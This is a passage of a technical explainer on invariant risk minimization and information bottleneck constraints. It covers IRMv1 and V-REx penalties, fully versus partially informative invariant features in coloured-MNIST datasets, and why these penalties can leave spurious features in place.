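# Information bottleneck constraints in invariant risk minimization

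## Learning from several environments, and what an information bottleneck is

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address the problem of models that do well on data like their training data but fail elsewhere. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues added a limit on how much information the model may keep about its input. They named the combination IB-IRM.

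In the usual illustration, a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues, a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

Later papers sometimes present the cow-and-camel example as a real experiment. Both Ahuja and colleagues and Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, attribute a network trained to classify cows and camels to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Beery and colleagues instead ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, which returned "cow" with 99% confidence for an animal in a pasture but left cows out of its top five labels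 for two beach scenes. Their main experiment used camera traps, which stay in one place, so the background hardly changes between images. A classifier trained on ten locations mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The scenery around the animal is therefore probably only part of what changes from place to place.

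### Environments, risk and the worst case

Each camera location is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. Machine-learning practitioners have mostly pooled and shuffled data from such sources. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the information that separates stable patterns from accidental ones. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between green and "cow" is strong in both countries, but it varies, while the link between a cow's shape and "cow" does not. Shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments.

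The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where $\ell$ could be the squared error, or simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The aim is a low risk in the worst environment that could come up, including environments absent from training:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

Success by this standard is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. It requires some restriction on the set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, for any two-class predictor one can imagine an environment in which every label is the opposite of the prediction.

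The restriction usually comes from structural equations, which set out how the data arise. In the version for linear regression,

$$Y^e \leftarrow w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}).$$

A fixed rule $w^*_{inv}$ computes the label from the invariant features $Z_{inv}$, plus noise. A fixed map $S$ mixes the invariant features with the spurious features $Z_{spu}$ to produce the input. Environments may differ in how often each feature value occurs, and in the noise, but not in the rule. The learner sees only the mixture, such as the pixels of a photograph rather than separate variables for shape and background.

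### From average loss to one classifier for all environments

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the pooled training data. A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why ERM picks up spurious features. Let $X_1$ be a random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

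A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so both weights change with the environment. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments puts a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on the spurious variable $X_2$. Its average squared error on the training data is about 0.94, a sixteenth of the error of 15 for the invariant rule, which predicts $Y$ by $X_1$. But one allowed environment sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$. The ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000 there, while the invariant rule does as well as before.

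Minimizing the error in the worst *training* environment instead does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, any solution to this problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. A large weight on $X_2$ still lowers any such average over these two environments.

IRM changes the problem by splitting the predictor in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" covers the last layer of a regression model too.) The method then solves

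$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments. The constraint requires one and the same classifier to be the best possible in every training environment, given the features that $\Phi$ supplies. Without it the problem is ERM again, with equal weight on each environment. For the squared error and the cross-entropy loss, the constraint amounts to a statement about averages: wherever two environments share a feature value $\Phi(X) = h$, the expected label given $h$ must be the same in both.

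In the example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the invariance constraint, because the coefficient 1 is optimal in both environments. A representation that keeps only $X_2$ fails, because the best coefficient is 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other. The gap is only about 0.02, so the constraint may rely on very small differences. A representation that throws everything away also satisfies the constraint, since a constant prediction is stable. Invariance alone is therefore not enough, and the objective includes the sum of risks to rule out stable but useless features.

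### The gradient penalty and the variance-of-risks penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, because checking each constraint means solving another optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, known as IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a dummy classifier, a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies the output. The gradient measures how much the risk in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero in every environment, a small rescaling would not lower the risk in any of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary risk.

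Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at this form after two failed attempts. The first penalty was the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. As a representation shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, least squares puts an ever larger weight on it, so the penalty jumps at the point where the feature disappears. They then measured how far $w$ violates the equations that define a least-squares optimum, which gives a smooth function. But shrinking the representation and enlarging the classifier to match can drive this penalty towards zero without changing any predictions. Fixing $w$ prevents this. They also proved that a fixed scalar is enough to monitor invariance for linear predictors with convex losses.

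With squared error, the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. For $\Phi = X_1$, it is zero in both environments of the example. For $\Phi = cX_2$ with $c \neq 0$, it is zero only at $c = 20/21$ in one environment and only at $c = 40/41$ in the other, so the penalty is positive for every nonzero $c$.

A close relative works on the risks themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, proposed minimizing

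$$\beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)$$

over the parameters $\theta$ of the model, where $m$ is the number of training environments. They call the method V-REx. With $\beta = 0$ it reduces to ERM, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on making the risks equal, if necessary by raising the risk in the easier environments. The reasoning is that a predictor leaning on background will do better where the background is more reliable, so that unequal risks betray a spurious feature.

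An invariant rule can also have unequal risks because the label is noisier in some environments than in others. In the example above, this is why the invariant rule has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The variance penalty penalizes the rule for this difference, but the IRMv1 penalty does not. Krueger and colleagues found in their own tests that V-REx does poorly when the inherent noise differs between environments, but does better than IRM on tasks where the mix of inputs also shifts from one environment to the next.

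Both ideas were first tested on image classifiers and now appear in work on other kinds of models. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, discuss both penalties as background to a method for language models. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies the worst-case objective and the IRM constraint to the editing of models that handle images and text. In any application, the penalties can leave spurious features in place when the invariant features already contain all the information in the input about the label, a problem that an information bottleneck might address.

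### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

Entropy measures uncertainty. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) defines it as the information in an outcome, averaged over all outcomes according to their probability. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none at all.

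Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy that $Y$ still has once $X$ is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then lays down a second coin that matches the first nine times in ten. Before looking at the second coin, an observer is 1 bit uncertain about the first. Afterwards 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the second coin carries about 0.53 bits about the first. If it matched only eight times in ten, it would carry about 0.28 bits. The background of an animal photograph is like the second coin. It tells the viewer something about the animal, though less than the animal does, and how much it tells depends on where the photographer was.

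Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used these quantities to say what a good summary is. Their concern was that ordinary compression theory needs someone to specify in advance which details of a signal matter. Speech is one of their examples. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and still preserves every word, but only a person interested in the words would call it a good summary. Their solution was to let a second variable $Y$ define what matters. The summary $\tilde X$ should retain as little as possible about $X$ and as much as possible about $Y$, which means minimizing

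$$I(\tilde X; X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X; Y).$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in V-REx. When it is zero, the best summary maps every input to the same point, and as $\beta$ grows the summary becomes more detailed. Tishby and colleagues stress that no single setting is right. Kudo states the principle as a constrained problem in which the summary must retain as much information about the label as possible without letting $I(X;\tilde X)$ exceed a set limit.

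In a neural network the summary is the representation $\Phi(X)$, and here the first term becomes simpler. By the definition above,

$$I(X; \Phi(X)) = H(\Phi(X)) - H(\Phi(X) \mid X).$$

If $\Phi$ is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, then nothing about $\Phi(X)$ remains uncertain once $X$ is known. The last term is zero, and

$$I(X; \Phi(X)) = H(\Phi(X)).$$

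Let $X$ be two tosses of a fair coin, which have an entropy of 2 bits, and let $\Phi$ count the heads. The count is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, which is also the amount of information it contains about the tosses. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch et al., 2020) uses this equality between entropy and information to measure how much of its input a trained network preserves.

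The identity requires a deterministic representation. Tishby and colleagues, who allow random representations, warn that the entropy of a random representation differs from the mutual information and is normally the wrong thing to minimize. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) argues that the choice between random and deterministic representations matters little for learning under shifts in the inputs, because deterministic ones can also be optimal. For continuous outputs, entropy is replaced by differential entropy, which has no lower bound, so Ahuja and colleagues add a little independent noise to the output to give it one.

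Low entropy thus becomes a requirement for a representation, alongside invariance. In the cow classifier, if the animal's shape determines the label, the background is what Kudo calls a redundant factor, and dropping it makes the representation smaller without losing information about the label. A learner with separate access to shape and background could look for the predictor that uses the fewest features. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues say in *Invariance Principle meets Information Bottleneck for OOD generalization*, the slides to their paper, that they limit information instead because the two are mixed.

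A limit on information does not, however, distinguish a cow from a field. Recording whether the background is green or beige takes one bit, while an animal's outline takes many more. If the background predicts the label well enough in the training data, the adequate representation with the least information may keep the field and drop the cow. IB-IRM tries to avoid this by applying the limit only among predictors that are already invariant and accurate. The question is whether adding compression to invariance removes the background or the animal.

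## Fully and partially informative invariant features

Whether compression removes the background or the animal depends largely on whether the background helps predict the label once the animal's shape is known. Ahuja and colleagues use the term fully informative invariant features (FIIF) for data where it doesn't, and partially informative invariant features (PIIF) for data where it does. They drew the distinction because IRM did much better than ERM on one dataset of coloured digits but no better on another that looks very similar.

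### The two definitions

Both definitions start from an invariant feature map $\Phi^*$. This is a function of the input whose output helps to predict the label, and for which $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)]$ is the same in every environment in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. For the cow photographs it would extract the animal's shape. The invariant features are fully informative if

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

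The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among all photographs with the same animal shape, the label then has the same distribution whatever the rest of the picture contains. The invariant features are partially informative if the independence fails somewhere:

$$Y^e \not\perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \quad \text{for some } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

Mutual information puts a number on the difference. Because $\Phi^*(X)$ is a function of $X$, the information in the input about the label splits into two parts:

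$$I(X;Y) = I(\Phi^*(X);Y) + I(X;Y \mid \Phi^*(X)).$$

The last term measures what the rest of the input adds to the invariant features. It is zero in every environment in the fully informative case and positive in at least one environment in the partially informative case.

The definitions cover all allowed environments, so a single environment outside the training set can make the features partially informative. The definitions also depend on the choice of $\Phi^*$. A map that returns the whole input satisfies the independence trivially, because it discards nothing. The distinction is meaningful only for a map that discards part of the input, and Ahuja and colleagues assume that the data contain a spurious feature for it to discard.

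Fully and partially informative invariant features usually go with different causal patterns. In the fully informative pattern, the invariant feature causes the label and is separately linked to the spurious feature. In the cow photographs, for example, the background is a noisy indicator of the animal. It is connected to the label only through the animal, so among photographs with the same animal shape, the background gives no further information about the label.

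In the partially informative pattern, the invariant feature causes the label and the label causes the spurious feature, so the spurious feature contains label noise that the invariant feature does not. The regression example with $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ has this form. The effect is the same if a hidden variable influences both the label noise and the spurious feature, or if the label causes both features.

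### Two datasets of coloured digits

AC-CMNIST is the coloured-digit dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave it this name in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, where AC stands for "anti-causal". Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, which is flipped with probability 0.25 to give the final label. The colour matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but is flipped with probability $p$, which is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

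The digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment, so it is an invariant feature. But the colour copies the label after the flip, and is therefore evidence about whether that particular label flipped. For an image of a 7, whose preliminary label is 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{red } 7) = \frac{0.75(1-p)}{0.75(1-p)+0.25p}, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid \text{green } 7) = \frac{0.75p}{0.75p+0.25(1-p)}.$$

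| Probability that the label is 1 | Training, $p=0.2$ | Training, $p=0.1$ | Test, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 of either colour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A red 7 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| A green 7 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

In both training environments, the best guess for a green 7 is label 0, even though the digit is evidence for label 1. A classifier that uses all the available information therefore predicts the label from the colour. Its accuracy is 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% on the test images.

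CS-CMNIST has no label flip, so a 7 has the label 1 whether it is red or green. CS stands for "covariate shift", which changes the distribution of the inputs but not that of the label given the input. In the original two-class version, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues coloured each digit at random, then kept the image with a probability that depended on whether its colour matched its label. This probability was 0.9 for matches and 0.1 for mismatches in the first training environment, 0.8 and 0.2 in the second, and 0.1 and 0.9 at test. The colour therefore agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, the same rates as in AC-CMNIST.

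Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues used a ten-class version for IB-IRM, where the label is the digit and each digit has its own colour. An image gets its digit's colour with probability 1.0 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, and a random colour otherwise. At test time, all colours are random. Each environment has 20,000 images.

In a third dataset, CF-CMNIST ("confounded"), also by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped. One colour appears mostly with flipped labels and the other mostly with unflipped ones. The colour is not an effect of the label, but it still adds information about the label beyond what the digit gives. The next table shows how much information the colour carries about the label, in bits, for the two training environments and then the test environment. The figures assume that all classes are equally common and that random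 colours come from the full set of ten.

| Dataset | What the colour follows | Colour alone | Colour, given the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-CMNIST | The final label | 0.28, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.41, 0.41 |
| CF-CMNIST | The label flip | 0, 0, 0 | 0.41, 0.21, 0.41 |
| CS-CMNIST, ten classes | The digit | 3.32, 2.60, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

How well a spurious feature predicts the label on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the invariant feature. In the first training environment of CS-CMNIST, the colour identifies the label perfectly but is redundant given the digit. In CF-CMNIST, the colour alone does not help predict the label, but combined with the digit it helps a classifier identify unreliable labels. In AC-CMNIST, the digit carries only 0.19 bits of information about the label, and the colour adds more than that in every environment.

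### Label noise

CS-CMNIST has clean labels and AC-CMNIST has noisy ones, which makes it easy to confuse "fully informative" with "noise-free". Ahuja and colleagues allow for noise in their model of the fully informative case:

$$Y^e \leftarrow \mathrm{I}\big(w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}\big) \oplus N^e, \qquad N^e \perp (Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}).$$

Here $\mathrm{I}$ is 1 if its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ flips the result whenever the noise $N^e$ equals 1, which happens with a fixed probability $q$ below one half. No classifier can have an error rate below $q$, but the rest of the input does not help predict which labels flipped, so the invariant features remain fully informative.

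The invariant features in AC-CMNIST would be fully informative if the colour copied the preliminary label and a quarter of the labels were flipped only afterwards. The labels would be as noisy as before, but the colour would carry no information about the flip. A 7 would therefore have the label 1 with probability 0.75 in every environment, whatever its colour.

Noise can also enter through selection, because discarding images by whether their colour matches a noisy label ties the colour to the noise. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues point out that the two-class CS-CMNIST has a stable relation between input and label only if the digit determines the label. By their formula, if 1% of the 7s had the wrong label before selection, the probability that a green 7 has the label 1 would be 0.92, 0.96 and 0.999 in the three environments. With 25% wrong labels, as in AC-CMNIST, it would be 0.25, 0.43 and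 0.96.

### A test on the whole input

Full informativeness has a consequence that data can contradict. For any input $x$ that occurs in environment $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e = x] = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) = \Phi^*(x)] = m(\Phi^*(x)).$$

The first equality holds because the invariant features are fully informative, so given those features, the rest of $x$ does not change the expected label. The second is invariance, with $m$ the same function in every environment. Together they imply that the expected label given the whole input is the same in every environment where that input occurs, so if it changes, the invariant features are not fully informative.

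The training data of AC-CMNIST rule out full informativeness, since a green 7 has the label 1 with probability 0.43 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. The regression example also fails this test, because the best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ between its environments, but CS-CMNIST passes it.

The test has to use the whole input, because colour is spurious in both CS-CMNIST and AC-CMNIST, so its relation to the label changes in both. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, check a single learned feature by comparing the distribution of labels given a classifier's prediction in the training data with the same distribution in a sample from a new environment. For an ERM classifier trained on coloured digits with a flip rate of 0.1, and 200 new images with a rate of 0.9, the p-value was close to zero. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on colour, but a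 colour-based classifier would also fail the check in the fully informative case.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Two training environments that both had a colour flip rate of 0.1 would give identical values of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, even though a third might reverse the colours. With numerical labels, an expectation can also miss a dependence. If the background affects only the label's noise level, the mean does not change even though the independence fails.

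A failure has more than one possible explanation, because the derivation also assumes invariance. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria et al., 2023) discusses concept drift, in which the relation between the causal features and the label changes across the training environments. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ then changes even if the background is irrelevant.

With real photographs, the same image rarely appears in two environments, so in practice one has to compare the estimates of trained models. In an imagined dialogue at the end of their paper, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement between ERM models trained on different environments may reveal spurious correlations, provided that the environments overlap. If one environment consists of photographs of birds and the other of sketches, there may be little to compare. Disagreement also does not show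 that the invariant features are only partially informative. In the CS-CMNIST environment where every digit has its own colour, a model could learn only the colours. It would then disagree, on any image whose colour does not match its digit, with a model that had learned the digits.

### Are human labels fully informative?

The failure of IRM on fully informative datasets would matter a great deal if most real datasets were of this kind. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues state that most human-labelled datasets are, because people label an image by the object and ignore the rest, but they give no count. They also assume that two photographic datasets are fully informative: Terra Incognita, a subset of the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, and a version of COCO that places everyday objects on coloured backgrounds.

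The reasoning comes from another imagined dialogue, in the IRM paper by Arjovsky and colleagues. One speaker reports the view of the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf that digit recognition runs against the causal direction, because the digit the writer had in mind causes the pixels. The other replies that the labels in most supervised learning are annotations. A person looks at the pixels and produces the label, so the pixels cause the label. Several annotators often work on the same data to make the labels nearly deterministic, and if they follow the same process everywhere, the relation between image and label is stable. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues add that the groups of annotators must not differ much between environments.

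This is a good argument that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is stable in annotated data. It does not quite show that the invariant features are fully informative, because annotators also see the background. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge by the background if the object is blurred, and they count such data as partially informative.

The blurred photographs don't fit the definitions neatly. Suppose that some animals are so blurred that their shape is useless, and that annotators everywhere write "cow" if the ground is green and "camel" if it is sand. The label now depends on the background even when the shape is fixed. But if 80% of the blurred animals in one country stand on green ground and 30% in another, the same percentages are labelled "cow", so shape is no longer an invariant feature for these pictures. The whole picture still has the same relation to the label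 in both countries, so the test on $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ would not detect a problem.

The example works better if the label records the true species, perhaps from a later, clearer photograph, and if blurred cows and blurred camels are equally common in every environment. Given only a blurred shape, the two species are then equally likely in every environment, while the background shifts the odds by an amount that depends on the environment. The example then fully meets the definition of partial informativeness.

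Many labels come from a separate measurement rather than from someone looking at the input. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray image labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. Because the label was not derived from the image, the same image need not indicate the same chance of a tumour in every hospital. The claim about human labels is most convincing for clear pictures of familiar objects. It is weaker for ambiguous pictures and does not apply to separately measured outcomes.

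### How other papers use the terms

Related conditions appear under other names, and not all are equivalent. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* describes a standard assumption called sufficiency, which holds when some predictor that uses only the invariant features achieves the lowest possible risk in every environment. Full informativeness implies sufficiency, but whether the converse holds depends on the loss. If the colours in AC-CMNIST flipped at a rate of 0.4, a 7 would have the label 1 with probability 0.82 when red and 0.67 when green. The best guess is 1 in both cases, so a predictor using only the digit would achieve the lowest error rate even though the colour adds information about the label.

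Ahuja, Wang and colleagues use a much weaker condition, which requires the independence to hold in at least one allowed environment. They proved that for squared error this condition makes the invariant predictor optimal in the worst case, if the expected label and the noise variance, conditional on the invariant features, are the same in every environment. AC-CMNIST meets the condition if the allowed environments include one with a colour flip rate of 0.5, where the colour is pure noise and no predictor can beat the invariant one.

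Some papers apply the labels inconsistently. In *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) list the independence of $X$ and $Y$ given the invariant features as one of three alternative causal assumptions. This condition is full informativeness, but they label it FIIF in one passage of the appendix and "PIIF assumption" in another. Checking which independence condition a paper states is therefore more reliable than relying on the abbreviation.

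Li and Xie use the terms as Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues defined them. They give a causal graph for each case and say their theory covers both. They require the label noise to be independent of the true feature but, unlike Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, not of the spurious one. However, their first lemma states that the lowest error of any linear classifier in any environment is the noise rate $q$. In AC-CMNIST the noise rate is 25%, but a classifier that follows the colour has an error of 10% in one of the training environments. The proof appears to require the noise to be independent of the spurious feature too, which would limit the guarantee to the fully informative case.

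## Why penalties on risks and gradients can leave spurious features in place

IRM detects spurious features through differences in the best classifier between training environments, and V-REx through differences in risk. When the invariant features are fully informative, there may be no such differences. A classifier can then have the lowest possible risk in every environment and still use a spurious feature, such as the background.

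### An example with two binary features

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with a small example based on one in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020). The invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is equal to it. The spurious feature agrees with the invariant one with a probability that depends on the environment:

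$$Y^e = X^e_{inv}, \qquad P(X^e_{spu} = X^e_{inv}) = p^e > \tfrac12.$$

In the animal photographs, $X_{inv} = 1$ could stand for the shape of a cow and $X_{spu} = 1$ for a green background. A linear classifier predicts the label 1 if

$$w_{inv}\,x_{inv} + w_{spu}\,x_{spu} \;\geq\; \tfrac12 (w_{inv} + w_{spu}),$$

and the label 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1 on the invariant feature and 0.5 on the spurious one, the threshold is 0.75.

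| $x_{inv}$ (the label) | $x_{spu}$ | Score | Prediction | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 (wrong) | No |

The classifier labels all four training inputs correctly, so its risk is zero in every environment and the variance of the risks is also zero. If the representation passes on both features unchanged, the classifier also satisfies the IRM constraint under the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), because zero is the lowest possible risk and these weights achieve it in every environment. The same is true of any weights with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$.

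Adding more environments does not help, because $p^e$ affects only how often each of the four inputs occurs. A classifier that gets all four right has no errors at any value of $p^e$, so even an environment where the background is usually misleading would not rule it out.

The classifier makes errors when the spurious feature takes a new value. For example, the feature might measure greenness, and the test photographs might be much greener than any in training. If $X_{spu} = 3$ for every test example, the classifier labels everything 1 and is wrong half the time. If $X_{spu}$ is 3 whenever the label is 0 and −3 whenever the label is 1, it is wrong every time. A classifier with no weight on the spurious feature makes no errors in either case.

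In practice IRMv1 uses a smooth loss, so the risks and gradients are not exactly zero, but they can be very small. For example, multiplying both weights and the threshold by 40 and using the logistic loss gives risks of about 0.000005 and 0.000009 in environments with $p^e = 0.9$ and $p^e = 0.8$, and squared gradients of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $8 \times 10^{-9}$. Even with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the gradient penalty adds only about 0.0001 to the objective.

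Good and bad classifiers can also tie under cross-entropy loss. Suppose each label flips with probability $q$, regardless of the input. Cross-entropy is lowest for a model that outputs the true probabilities, $1-q$ on one side of the threshold and $q$ on the other. A model can output these probabilities on all the training data while still giving weight to a spurious feature, as Ahuja and colleagues show in a related example.

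### Why a margin leaves room for a spurious weight

The same thing happens with many features if there is a gap between the two classes. In the fully informative model of Ahuja and colleagues, the label is 1 when $w^*_{inv} \cdot Z_{inv} \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, apart from random flips with probability $q$. Let $s$ be +1 for inputs on the positive side of this boundary and −1 for inputs on the negative side. The argument needs two conditions on the training data:

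$$s\,(w^*_{inv} \cdot z_{inv}) \geq c > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|z_{spu}\| \leq M.$$

The first means that every input lies at least a margin $c$ away from the boundary, which Ahuja and colleagues call strict separability. The second means that the spurious features are bounded. Now add a vector of weights $\gamma$ on the spurious features, with length at most $c/(2M)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these weights change the score by at most

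$$|\gamma \cdot z_{spu}| \leq \|\gamma\|\,\|z_{spu}\| \leq \frac{c}{2}.$$

The score therefore stays on the same side of the boundary, at least $c/2$ away from it, so no training prediction changes. The error rate is still $q$ in every environment, which is the lowest possible. So this classifier is a solution to ERM, IRM and V-REx.

The input $X$ is a linear and invertible mixture of the features, so any weights on the features correspond to some weights on $X$, and the mixing doesn't affect the argument.

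In the two-feature example, the margin and the bound are both ½ when both features are measured from their midpoint of ½. The argument therefore allows a spurious weight of up to 0.5, the weight used above. This limit is stricter than necessary, since any weight below 1 would work.

Boundedness is easy to satisfy because pixel values have a fixed range, but separability is harder. If some training animals had shapes arbitrarily close to the boundary between cow and camel, even a tiny weight on the background would push a few of them across it. This would raise the training error slightly, so ERM alone would favor removing the weight.

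### Support overlap

Whether a leftover spurious weight does harm depends on the values that come up at test time. The support of a feature is the set of values it can take, meaning those with positive probability or, for a continuous feature, positive density. Write $\mathcal{Z}^e_{inv}$ for the support of the invariant features in environment $e$. These features satisfy support overlap if

$$\mathcal{Z}^e_{inv} \subseteq \bigcup_{e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \mathcal{Z}^{e'}_{inv} \qquad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

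Support overlap for the invariant features means that every value they take in any allowed environment also occurs in some training environment, though perhaps at a different frequency. Support overlap for the spurious features is defined the same way, using $\mathcal{Z}^e_{spu}$. Joint support overlap requires every combination of $(Z_{inv}, Z_{spu})$ that occurs in an allowed environment to occur in training too. If all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, an allowed environment with a cow on sand violates joint overlap, even though cows and sand both appear in training.

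Ahuja and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success without overlap for the invariant features, when those features are bounded, strictly separable and have at least two dimensions. Their argument uses the fact that two different boundaries can fit the same training data. Suppose two measurements describe an animal's shape. In the training data, cows have the values $(1, t)$ and camels have $(-1, t)$, with $t$ anywhere between −1 and 1. The true rule is that an animal is a cow if the first measurement is positive. A tilted rule classifies it as a cow if the first measurement plus 0.4 times the second is positive. The two rules agree on every training animal because the second measurement changes the score by at most 0.4. But an animal at $(1, -5)$ has a tilted score of $1 - 2 = -1$, so the tilted rule classifies it as a camel even though it is a cow under the true rule.

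The same training data could have come from either rule. A deterministic algorithm returns one classifier for those data, and this classifier can match at most one of the two rules everywhere. If the other rule is true, the classifier is wrong at some point, and an allowed environment may consist of that point alone. Its error rate there is $1-q$ instead of $q$. Since infinitely many tilts fit the data, a deterministic algorithm succeeds for at most one of infinitely many possible rules. It could still return the true rule by chance, so the theorem excludes a guarantee of success but not success in a particular case. In the two-feature example, the data don't determine the threshold, because cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 fit equally well but classify a value of 0.4 differently.

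This argument does not involve the spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues note that it also applies to partially informative invariant features. Compression cannot help either, because both boundaries use only invariant features.

Full overlap for the invariant features is more than one needs. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replace it with a condition on classifiers. Consider all the linear classifiers that use only the invariant features. Those with the lowest error on the pooled training environments must also have the lowest error in each test environment:

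$$F(Z^{tr}_{inv}, Y^{tr}) \subseteq F(Z^{e}_{inv}, Y^{e}),$$

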